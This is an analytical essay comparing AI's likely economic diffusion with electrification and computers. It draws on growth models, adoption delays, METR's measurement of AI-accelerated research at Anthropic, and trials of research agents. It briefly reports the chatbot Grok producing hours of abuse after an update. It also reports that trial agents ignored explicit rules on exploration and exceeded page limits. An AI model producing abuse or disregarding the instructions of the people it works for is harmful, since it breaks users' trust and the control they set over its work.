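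The model draws on historical evidence for its elasticity of 0.5, which goes back to an estimate of how firms substitute between groups of occupations. But the number of tasks AI affects, how widely people use it and how much it helps are all assumptions that define the scenarios, so the model can't show how fast AI will spread. It is useful for working out what would happen to the economy if AI were like the internet, and how different the economy would be if it weren't.

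Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults for their expectations. When they put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. The three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the small effects seen so far fit the early years of the extreme scenario as well as they fit the modest one.

### AI as a method of invention

Electric motors made factories more productive but did little of the work of inventing new machines. AI might do that work, and whether it does affects how long any rise in growth would last. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), economists at the Federal Reserve Board and the Brookings Institution distinguish three kinds of invention and give a historical example of each.

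The light bulb made work easier and safer, but once every workplace had one there was nothing more to gain. If such an invention raises output per hour by 5% over ten years, it adds about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth during that decade and nothing afterward. The dynamo, like other general-purpose technologies, brought gains in overlapping waves. The microscope was an invention in the method of invention, a kind that makes research more productive and can raise growth for longer.

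Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope. They find this encouraging but give no growth forecast. They also note that the present growth trend includes gains from earlier information technology, which are fading. Generative AI has to replace those gains before it can raise growth above that trend.

How much a better microscope is worth depends on what happens to research as knowledge accumulates. Jones and Tonetti use the equation

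new ideas each year = q × R × Q^(−2),

where R is research effort, Q is the stock of ideas so far and q is a constant. When the stock doubles, the same effort produces only a quarter as many new ideas. If AI doubled research effort once and for all, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 26% larger than otherwise, and its growth would return to the old rate. The exponent comes from earlier work by Jones and others on how research productivity has fallen. Coey doubts that it will stay the same, since AI could help scientists find and combine earlier results. If research didn't get harder at all as ideas accumulated, the exponent would be 0 and the same doubling would eventually double the stock.

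This explains a finding that Korinek and colleagues call surprising. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because physical tasks still slow research down and new ideas accumulate slowly. They say this is probably a lower bound, since the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. More than one economist who reviewed it thought Anthropic might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) likewise traces economists' opposing views of AI and discovery to their assumptions about how knowledge is produced.

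### How far each forecast moves

The table shows what each forecast takes from the past and what happens when that input changes.

| Forecast | Input from the past | Result | Result with a different input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, growth | Automation in private business since 1950 | 2.5% a year in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 with the computer industry's record |
| Jones and Tonetti, AI doing all cognitive work | Elasticity of 0.3 | Output up 19% | Up 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, and 3.4 times as high at 0.75 |
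| OECD | Adoption speeds of electricity and computers | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | Roughly half the gain with half the adoption |
| Baily and colleagues | Resemblance to the light bulb, dynamo or microscope | No figure | A temporary rise in growth, or a longer one |
| Moll and Imas | Present growth of about 2%, and long lags | 4 to 5% a year as a baseline | Explosive growth in a textbook model without the lags |
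| Korinek and colleagues | An impact like the internet's | GDP up 1.6% by 2030 | Up 8.3% or 32% if AI does more and spreads faster |

The most important inputs to these models are those that set how quickly AI automates tasks. Economists have reasonable evidence that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, which makes it unlikely that AI could transform the economy by doing only a few things very well. They have no comparable evidence on how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks. When a model produces slow growth because economists set its automation rate to that of the past seventy years, the result shows what follows if AI resembles earlier technologies, but it isn't separate evidence that AI does resemble them.

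Because clear precedents are lacking, Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors tried to avoid choosing one by asking about 6,000 executives what they expect from AI, as Markus' Academy (2026) reports. AI had done little for productivity or employment at their firms in the previous three years, but they expected it to double productivity growth in the next three. Managers know their own firms' plans better than economists do, but they have never seen a technology like this one, and their enthusiasm may partly reflect media coverage.

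### Who buys the output

The economist Diane Coyle objects that models like these leave out demand. They estimate how much the economy could produce and assume that someone will buy it. If AI displaces many workers, those workers will spend less, so firms will sell less and have less reason to invest in more AI.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't produce a slump in which displaced workers cut their spending and other people lose their jobs as a result. This matters in their extreme scenario, where by 2030 the economy is 32% larger than it would be without AI, but the share going to workers falls from 60% to 45%. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.6, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Practically all the extra income goes to the owners of capital, so growth of 15% a year would require them to buy the extra output or firms to invest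 it.

Demand could also push growth up for a while. Several of Anthropic's reviewers pointed out that its model leaves out spending on data centres. The historical inputs don't settle which effect would be larger, because elasticities and adoption rates don't show who will have money to spend.

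## Whether the causes of past delay apply to AI

The adoption speeds of electricity and computers help predict AI's only if AI faces the same obstacles to about the same degree. The best-known argument that it doesn't is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the writer Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They expect AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become capable enough to overcome most obstacles. They also argue that AI was already spreading in ways earlier technologies did not, which can be checked for each cause of past delay.

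### Price and access

For decades, electric power was too expensive for many factories, and farmers waited for tractors that were worth the money. People mostly haven't had to wait like this for AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor think this changes how adoption feels more than how fast it happens. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that people now have to keep deciding whether to use AI for each new purpose, and nearly always decide not to. Even so, someone who reconsiders every few months will probably adopt sooner than someone who has to wait five years for the first chance.

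Price still matters for AI agents that do long jobs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a $3,000 budget for model use over six days' work, plus computing power for experiments. The agents spent somewhat over $1,000 each, about what many American employees earn in a week. An employer would need good results to justify spending that much, although the price of a given level of ability may well fall.

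### Learning by users

A hospital that wanted a sepsis model in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay the supplier, connect the software to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can consult a chatbot by typing a question. Alexander and colleagues think this ease of adoption makes AI abnormal. They argue that AI is general and humanlike enough to fit into existing work, much as a lawyer might consult a paralegal. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

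Those figures probably count a lot of light use. The American Medical Association's figure for second opinions on a diagnosis was only 12%, so measured use depends heavily on whom researchers ask and what they count. Alexander and colleagues reply that hours of use are a poor measure too, because people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. This is a fair criticism of using the share of work hours to measure influence, but it doesn't show that such influence is common.

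They also argue that the boldest adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones, such as hospitals. The boldest adopters determine when a new use first appears, but the effect on the economy also depends on everyone else. If one of ten equally large law firms halves its costs and the others change nothing, their combined costs fall by only 5%, at least until the bold firm takes its rivals' clients.

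Supervising AI agents is a new skill, and managers who delegate work to them have to learn what to check. The two agents in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues did not follow explicit rules about how long to explore a problem and how often to seek reviews. Both also wrote papers that exceeded the intended conference's nine-page limit, which would have disqualified the papers. Better models could remove much of this burden, so the remaining delay depends partly on how much the models improve.

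### Reorganisation, and AI that does the reorganising

Redesigning factories for electric motors took experienced architects and engineers, who were scarce. An AI agent might do this kind of work itself. It could map how an office handles orders, write new procedures, move the records and coach the staff, and its developer could run as many copies as customers would pay for. AI would then supply much of the complementary investment needed for its own adoption.

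The most important difference that critics claim between AI and the dynamo is the range of work AI could do. The blogger theahura (2026) makes an extreme version of this claim in *AI is not a normal technology*. A car may revolutionise transport without changing how baristas make coffee, but AI could in principle do any job, including managing other AIs and any new jobs that automation creates. The post adds that if AI can't yet do a task, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings.

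The argument that AI will end up doing every job has three premises: there is some number of jobs, AI will end up doing any job it does better than people, and AI can do everything better. The second premise leaves out most of what economists study as diffusion. Many farms kept horses for years after tractors could do some of the horses' work better, and a licensing rule can reserve a job for people indefinitely. Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish when AI will take over these jobs.

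Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so improving its design won't remove them. In their guide, they add that AI rarely speeds up the slowest part of a workflow, because earlier waves of technology have already produced many of the available gains, and the parts that are still slow are often limited by regulation or other outside constraints. They also note that OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, so at least in 2025, a leading AI company still needed people to help others adapt to its product.

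The reply is convincing for only some parts of a reorganisation. AI may draft procedures and convert records cheaply, but persuading two departments to merge is harder to automate because somebody loses a budget or a job. Suppose a reorganisation takes ten years, with four spent on design, conversion and training and six on reaching agreement and renewing contracts. If AI made the first part instantaneous, the reorganisation would still take six years. Nobody has measured how real reorganisations divide between the two, so we can't use this example to estimate how much time AI would save.

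New firms could avoid the problem because they have no old departments to merge. They still have to grow, though. If they start with 1% of a market, the time they take to reach half of it is

years = ln(99) / ln(1 + g),

where g is how much faster their sales grow each year than those of the old firms.

| Growth relative to old firms | Years from 1% to 50% of the market |
|---|---|
| 20% a year | 25 |
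| 50% a year | 11 |
| 100% a year | 7 |

New firms could change an industry within a decade even if no old firm reorganised, but only if they keep growing very fast. Such growth is easier to imagine for software companies than for hospitals, which need buildings, licences and patients nearby.

The evidence that AI could run such firms is limited but no longer negligible. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. People had to step in once, when it lost track of where certain login details were stored. In a harder test, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the verdict on whether AI could automate the group was "not yet". Publishing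 one app is far from running a business, but it shows that AI, unlike the dynamo, can do some of a firm's work with little human help.

### What organisations do with information

Political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the terms of this dispute. Their paper *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, compares AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which are all ways of organising relations among people. It builds on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which argued that large models are mainly a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, and that treating them as intelligent agents is a mistake.

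Large societies need summaries, such as prices and census categories, because nobody can keep track of millions of people. What a summary leaves out can favour one group over another. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Owners of grain elevators then mixed good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade, at the farmers' expense. Farrell and Shalizi see a language model as another such summary, of an enormous body of text.

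Their account helps separate the parts of reorganisation that AI could speed up from those it could not. The branches of the American armed forces use such different vocabularies that the Department of Defense runs a programme to standardise their terms. Language models are very good at translating between jargons and can connect records scattered across field offices. But the Air Force and the Navy would still compete for money, and each might use the better information against the other.

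Farrell and Shalizi go further and argue that even a plausible form of artificial general intelligence descended from today's systems couldn't replace bureaucracy. Officials have to choose between aims that have no common measure. An American jobs agency of the 1930s, for instance, had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving immediate help to the unemployed, and no calculation could settle the right balance. Farrell and Shalizi also expect AI to handle unusual cases badly, because developers train it to do well on average.

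The argument about incompatible aims is sound, but it applies to human officials too. It shows that somebody has to make a political choice, but doesn't settle whether people would let an AI system make it or whether the system would choose worse than an official. The claim that AI systems handle unusual cases poorly is about performance, which could change with better models.

Farrell and Shalizi decline to predict the outcome. They regard AI as another stage of an industrial revolution that began two centuries ago, a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. But they stress that industrialisation created new institutions even as old ones held it back. If AI also creates new institutions, measuring how long organisations take to "adapt" may be misleading, because they would have no fixed final state to reach.

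### Old plant and old expertise

Factory owners waited for their buildings to wear out before they redesigned production. Most office work has no equivalent of the multi-storey mill, and AI companies rather than their customers pay for the specialised hardware. Alexander and colleagues concede that AI faces more barriers in physical work, especially if it needs robots and refitted factories. They think AI's help with planning and paperwork will make these barriers surmountable, but a factory owner who has just bought machines will still have a reason to keep them.

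Expertise in the old way of working may delay offices more, but a fairly small head start with the new way can remove a long delay. In the earlier example based on Atkeson and Kehoe's model, an experienced owner made 130 units with the old design and at first only 120 with the new one. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing. If this raises the new design's initial output by 10%, as experience would, the owner makes 132 units and gains by switching at once.

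That head start covers only recorded knowledge. A firm also relies on unrecorded knowledge, such as which supplier is unreliable and which customers will accept a late delivery. Alexander and colleagues think AI could learn from experience much faster than it does now. Self-driving cars needed years to learn to drive, but teenagers learn in a few months of irregular practice. Teenagers start with some sixteen years of experience of the physical world, but the example still shows that much faster learning is possible.

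It doesn't show when AI will learn a firm's unwritten habits. If an AI system could pick them up as quickly as a good new employee, this cause of delay would mostly disappear. If it needs thousands of examples of each habit, many firms won't have enough, and theahura's plan to record people at work would be slow and expensive.

### Law and liability

Alexander and colleagues expect people to use AI without waiting for institutions to approve it. Employees use chatbots against company policy, and patients ask chatbots questions they would once have asked a doctor. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced hours of abuse after what they describe as an untested update. Its developer took it down briefly, and people kept using it after it was restored. The most important adopters in their scenario are AI laboratories, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces,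 all of which face fewer restrictions than hospitals do. In one survey they cite, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

Most of these examples involve advice, which people are generally free to seek. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices overlap, so a doctor who consults a chatbot is still responsible for the treatment. The law therefore delays AI that replaces a professional much more than AI that assists one. Some of these rules, such as the rule that only a licensed lawyer may give legal advice, would apply however good the software became, until a legislature or court changed them.

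Alexander and colleagues answer that the owners of a superintelligent system could use it to influence officials and cut red tape. This assumes the capability in dispute. It also assumes that officials and voters wouldn't resist, although regulators can tighten rules quickly when something goes wrong, as California did with Waymo's freeway service.

### AI research as the hardest test

AI laboratories face few of the obstacles above. Their staff are expert users, their work is mostly digital and requires no licence, and the companies are too young to have much old equipment. If AI can take over their research, its capabilities could improve far faster than those of any earlier general-purpose technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gradual increase in automation instead of a single moment when AI begins to improve itself. Alexander and colleagues reply that their forecast contains no sudden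 jump either, because even a very steep exponential curve is continuous. The two sides therefore disagree about how steep the curve will be.

The most direct measurement so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

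Using an index that combines benchmark scores, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's help.

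In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers.

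Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Decrypt reported that the laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that the laboratory credited the new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's senior leaders, said that AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

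The measured index deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, but both statements can be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need AI's help just to keep up its old pace. The two companies may also differ in how well they use AI or in how they measure progress. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so whatever speed-up Anthropic got from AI had not yet put it ahead on that index of a rival that reported none.

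Workplace adoption has also not sped up nearly as much as Anthropic's progress. The share of American employees who use AI daily rose by only four percentage points between autumn 2025 and August 2026, according to Gallup. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that diffusion has its own pace, but a year is too short to show how organisations will respond to the new models.

### Research that nobody can check automatically

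Kirgis and colleagues tested AI research more directly, though on a very small scale. They chose two research questions from papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading conference but had not yet published. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data did not include the unpublished answers. They then asked researchers who had written the original papers, and had worked on the same question for months, to grade the results.

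The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the human researchers', but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in the agents' self-reviews, yet the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

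The agents did much better at the engineering. They debugged their computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and people had to fix only one technical fault. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. A second trial of one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, ended in similar failures of judgement.

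Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan helped run the trial, and its result suits their view, although the team released the reviews and many of the records so that others could judge. The trial is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 could do the engineering but lacked the judgement. Developers have since released stronger models, and the trial can't show how long that limitation will last.

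Agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) also chose their own questions. Two newer AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed five of the resulting papers and gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10, respectively. They rated the papers highly for correctness but much lower for novelty. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly have guessed the main answer from the study's setup. AI reviewers may share the agents' blind spots, but the pattern resembles what the human experts found.

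AI's record in mathematics in 2026 was very different. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI says in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the proof had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, one day after the models found it.

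These proofs show that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. Narayanan and Kapoor can still explain the contrast with their distinction between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. Software can check a proof of a conjecture that a mathematician has already stated, but it can't decide whether a research question is worth asking or whether a failed experiment should end a project. The distinction fits the evidence of 2026 well, but more tasks could become easy to check. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable automatic judge of research would let developers train agents to do research. The AI reviews in their trial agreed with many of the experts' criticisms, but both papers were bad, so the trial can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

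It also matters how much of AI research is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Much of the work is improving a known score, which agents already do well. By the same arithmetic as for weak links, research would go ten times as fast if AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. AI could therefore greatly speed up progress before it learns to choose good questions, even if people's judgement still limits the final speed.

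### Money and comforting precedents

The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, distrusts the search for precedents. He argues that people facing uncertainty turn to history for a story with a reassuring ending, though they often leave the ending unstated. His examples include fascism, which lost, and the nuclear arms race, which governments managed. He doesn't discuss electricity or Narayanan and Kapoor, but the story of factory electrification also ends well, with a surge in productivity. A comforting precedent can still be accurate, so his warning is a reason to check the comparison, not to expect fast change.

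More specifically, Tooze objects to comparing today's AI race to the Manhattan Project, because investors and borrowed money are driving AI. He repeats a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Companies that have borrowed heavily need paying customers soon, which gives them a strong reason to make adoption easy. This has some precedent, since Detroit Edison was offering to lend factories motors in 1905. Reliance on investors could also slow AI down if they lose patience and developers have to raise prices.

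### Which delays are likely to remain

| Cause of past delay | Prospect for AI | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Price and access | Mostly gone for chatbots, smaller for agents | A fall in investment that raises prices |
| Learning by users | Short for simple uses, longer for supervising agents | Agents that follow instructions reliably |
| Reorganisation | Design work may shrink, but reaching agreement will still take time | AI with good judgement on open-ended work, or new firms that grow very fast |
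| Old plant and expertise | Persists in factories, uncertain in offices | AI that learns a firm's unwritten habits quickly |
| Law and liability | Small for advice, persistent where the law requires a person | New laws, or developers who accept liability |

Cheaper access has already removed one of the delays that held back electricity, so assuming that AI will also take forty years to spread would probably overstate the wait. Legal requirements and conflicts of interest don't disappear when models improve, which makes an economy-wide transformation within a year or two hard to believe. The timing between those extremes depends heavily on whether AI acquires the judgement and the knowledge of particular workplaces that agents lacked in 2026. The history of factory electrification can't settle that question, because electric motors could be useful without either.

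## Whether the historical evidence is independent of evidence about machine learning

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast would be in a strong position if it didn't depend on what AI systems can do. Evidence about machine learning goes out of date within months, but new AI results don't change how long factories took to electrify. A forecaster could then treat the history of technology and the study of AI systems as two separate reasons to expect slow change, and keep one if the other failed. Whether they are separate depends on what "independent" means.

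### Three kinds of independence

Two pieces of evidence are independent in origin if people gathered them separately. In this sense, the historical evidence is about as independent of evidence about machine learning as evidence can be. Census clerks counted horsepower in 1909, long before language models existed, and the people who design AI benchmarks don't consult that census.

Two pieces of evidence have independent errors if a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely. This is mostly true of the historical evidence and the evidence about machine learning. If Devine misjudged how many factories used line shafts, METR's measurements of AI would be no less accurate. But whoever chooses which histories to retell in a debate about AI usually has a view about AI already, and that view can distort how they use both kinds of evidence. A writer who thinks language models are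 overrated, for example, may pick slow precedents and also read benchmark scores sceptically.

Conditional independence is more demanding, and it determines whether two pieces of evidence add up. The philosopher Branden Fitelson analysed it in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (2001). He called two pieces of evidence independent with respect to a hypothesis if the support each gives doesn't depend on whether one already has the other. On a common measure of support, this holds if the two are statistically unrelated once one knows whether the hypothesis is true. Their effects then multiply:

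odds after both = odds before × P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | H) / P(E₂ | not H).

H is the hypothesis, E₁ and E₂ are the pieces of evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". If each piece is three times as likely when H is true as when it is false, one piece raises belief in H from 50% to 75%, and both together raise it to 90%.

The history of technology is not independent of evidence about machine learning when both are used to test the hypothesis that AI will change society slowly. How much electrification supports that hypothesis depends on how similar AI is to electricity, which people learn partly by studying AI.

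### How much the resemblance premise matters

Suppose that, given the historical record, slow change is 90% likely if AI resembles past technologies in the respects that set the speed of their diffusion. Suppose it is 40% likely if AI doesn't resemble them, since AI could also be slow for reasons of its own, such as a political ban. These numbers are only an illustration. If r is the probability of the resemblance premise, then

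P(slow change) = 0.9 × r + 0.4 × (1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.5 × r.

To see how much the history contributes, imagine that electricity and computers had instead transformed the economy within five years. Slow change from AI might then be only 10% likely if AI resembled them, but still 40% likely if it didn't.

| Belief in resemblance | Slow change, given the actual history | Slow change, given a fast history | Difference |
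|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 13% | 72 points |
| 50% | 65% | 25% | 40 points |
| 20% | 50% | 34% | 16 points |

The evidence about factories is the same in every row, but replacing the slow history with a fast one changes the forecast by 72 points for someone confident that AI resembles past technologies and by 16 points for someone who doubts it.

More historical evidence can't make up for this doubt. If economists studied a hundred more general-purpose technologies and found that all of them spread slowly, the 90% might rise to 100%. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AI resembles those technologies would then put the probability of slow change at 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%, and further cases couldn't raise it.

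The historical record doesn't support raising r itself, which is the one way around this ceiling. Raising r would be reasonable if the further cases differed greatly from one another and were all equally slow, because we could then conclude that differences between technologies rarely matter. But steam took about 80 years to raise productivity much, while hybrid corn took 4 to 12 years to spread through a region once farmers had a version they could use.

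Evidence about AI systems can raise or lower r, the probability that AI resembles past technologies. An AI agent might, for example, reorganise a medium-sized company with no human help. If that result were three times as likely when AI does not resemble past technologies, r would fall from 50% to 25%, and the probability of slow change would fall from 65% to about 53%. If the agent instead failed, as the research agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues did, and failure were twice as likely when AI does resemble past technologies, r would rise from 50% to 67%, and the probability of slow change would rise from 65% to 73%.

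### What makes an analogy relevant

The resemblance premise requires AI to be like electricity only in some respects. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two things from the causal relations within each. Echoes are like reflections, for example, and loudness is like brightness, but a physicist can use sound to learn about light only if the causes that connect the properties of sound have counterparts in light. She also required that the two have no known difference in anything essential to those causes.

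By this standard, counting similarities is nearly useless. AI and electric motors both need power stations and a lot of copper, but that has nothing to do with how fast an accounting department changes its routines. The comparison is useful because factory owners had arranged their machines around shafts and belts, which delayed the gains from motors, and an office's procedures might delay the gains from AI in the same way.

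Paul Bartha developed a stricter test in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). Someone who predicts by analogy should first set out what produced the result in the known case, including anything that could have prevented it but was absent. They should then check each factor in the new case. When factories adopted electric motors, one absent factor was a machine that could plan its own installation. If AI can do part of the complementary investment it needs, it can counteract delay in a way that earlier technologies hardly could.

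The historical data are seriously limited because they can't be used to estimate the effect of something that was missing from every past case. A drug trial in which no patient took the drug would have the same problem, however many patients it had. Estimating the effect, which may turn out to be small, requires evidence from AI systems and the firms that use them.

### Whether a breakthrough should matter

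In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise readers not to count a new breakthrough against their view. But they concede in a footnote that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. The advice conflicts with this concession unless a breakthrough has no effect on how likely recursive self-improvement is.

The conflict follows from the arithmetic. Suppose the normal-technology view has a 50% chance of being wrong if recursive self-improvement happens and a 15% chance if it doesn't. If the probability of recursive self-improvement is 10%, the view's overall chance of being wrong is 0.5 × 10% + 0.15 × 90% = 18.5%. If a breakthrough raises that probability to 30%, the chance of being wrong rises to 25.5%. Other numbers would change the size of the increase, but there is always an increase if the view is more likely to be wrong with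 recursive self-improvement than without it, as the footnote acknowledges it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the field is far from recursive self-improvement, and they don't expect it to produce superintelligence even if it happens. Both opinions reduce the increase without eliminating it.

The advice is still sensible for most announcements. Someone who already expects capabilities to improve quickly should change their mind only when a result surprises them and bears on the causes of delay. GPT-5 was mainly an improvement in usability, so it was weak evidence about recursive self-improvement, whether people were disappointed or impressed. A model that reliably chose good research questions would be stronger evidence.

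In practice, Narayanan and Kapoor treat machine-learning evidence as relevant. The guide describes plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for testing AI agents, into an early warning of when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They write that when agents reach those thresholds, the results will "much more acutely stress our theses" about barriers outside the technology. At STABL, Kapoor and colleagues also plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, to get early warning of its effects. These plans are easier to defend than the advice about tomorrow's breakthrough, because they make clear what kind of evidence would count against the view.

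They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale" rather than slightly wrong. The same applies to the example above. A person who is 50% sure that AI resembles past technologies thinks one of two very different accounts is right but doesn't know which, rather than expecting AI to be halfway between a dynamo and a superintelligence. A forecast of 65% averages the two accounts and hides how different their outcomes would be.

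### Histories that share a source

Several historical cases count as more than one piece of evidence only if they are also independent of each other. David's work makes this doubtful, because he studied the dynamo in order to explain the computer. Solow had remarked on the missing productivity gains three years earlier, and David looked for an older technology with the same puzzle and found a very good match. The likeness between the two delays is therefore partly a result of his search. If he had wanted a precedent for quick gains, he could have tried the British railways, which produced gains sooner than stationary steam engines did.

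Later writers reused David's account, which itself drew on Devine's reconstruction of the factories. David and Wright extended the argument to the 1920s, and Crafts used their estimate of spillovers in his comparison with steam and computers. Atkeson and Kehoe built a model of the explanation, and DeLong applied its lesson to AI. Most of these writers worked from the same few sources, so a reader who finds the story in all these places may wrongly think that many researchers have confirmed it.

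In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that two agreeing reports from one source can sometimes be stronger evidence than two agreeing reports from different sources. In a simplified version of their model, a source has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it reports the truth. Otherwise it gives a random answer each time and answers "slow" 20% of the time. An unreliable source would answer "slow" twice only 4% of the time, so two "slow" answers from the same source are evidence that it is reliable.

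François Claveau questioned this picture of error in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013), because many unreliable sources are biased rather than random and give the same wrong answer every time. The table compares the cases using the same two probabilities.

| Where two reports of "slow" come from | How many times likelier they are if the truth is "slow" |
|---|---|
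| One source whose errors are random | 7.3 |
| Two separate sources | 5.1 |
| One source whose errors are always the same | 2.3 |

If the source is biased, the second report adds nothing, since a single report also gives 2.3. Claveau's version seems closer to how history is written. A historian who believes that reorganisation causes delay will look for it in the next industry too, and will usually find some. Claveau also considered sources that are only partly independent, and found that more independence does not always make the evidence stronger, so the number of separate archives is not a complete guide to its strength either.

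Some of the historical evidence comes from outside this chain, including Comin and Hobijn's adoption lags and the hydropower study by Fiszbein and colleagues, which dated the first gains much earlier than David did. The best independent support for David's account is the computer boom that began in 1995. He had argued five years earlier that weak productivity figures didn't mean computers were useless, so he could not have fitted his account to the boom. The boom confirmed that gains can follow a long wait, but it was a single case and soon faded.

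### Which past to use

An accurate history of technology helps predict how AI will spread only if it covers technologies that resemble AI in relevant ways. Choosing those technologies is an example of the reference class problem. A fifty-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons belongs to several groups with different death rates, and the death rates don't show which group an insurer should use for her. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of this problem, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. His remedy was to treat conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, history may support a probability of slow change given that AI is a general-purpose technology like earlier ones, without supporting any unconditional probability of slow change.

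AI could plausibly go into several classes.

| Reference class | What happened in past cases | What would put AI in the class |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Decades passed before large productivity gains | Its users have to reorganise first |
| Services on devices people already own | Some gained hundreds of millions of users within a few years | People have little to buy or install |
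| Increases in the number of minds producing ideas | Growth sped up over thousands of years | AI can do research |
| Predictions that machines would soon do all human work | They failed | Today's forecasts are no better founded than the old ones |

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, is a famous member of the last class. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

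The class of technologies Narayanan and Kapoor use is very mixed, since it includes both electricity, with an average adoption lag of 47 years, and the internet, with a lag of 6 years. A narrower class would be more relevant but would contain fewer cases. The class of general-purpose technologies that help to reorganise their users' work has perhaps one past member, the computer, and even the computer is a doubtful fit.

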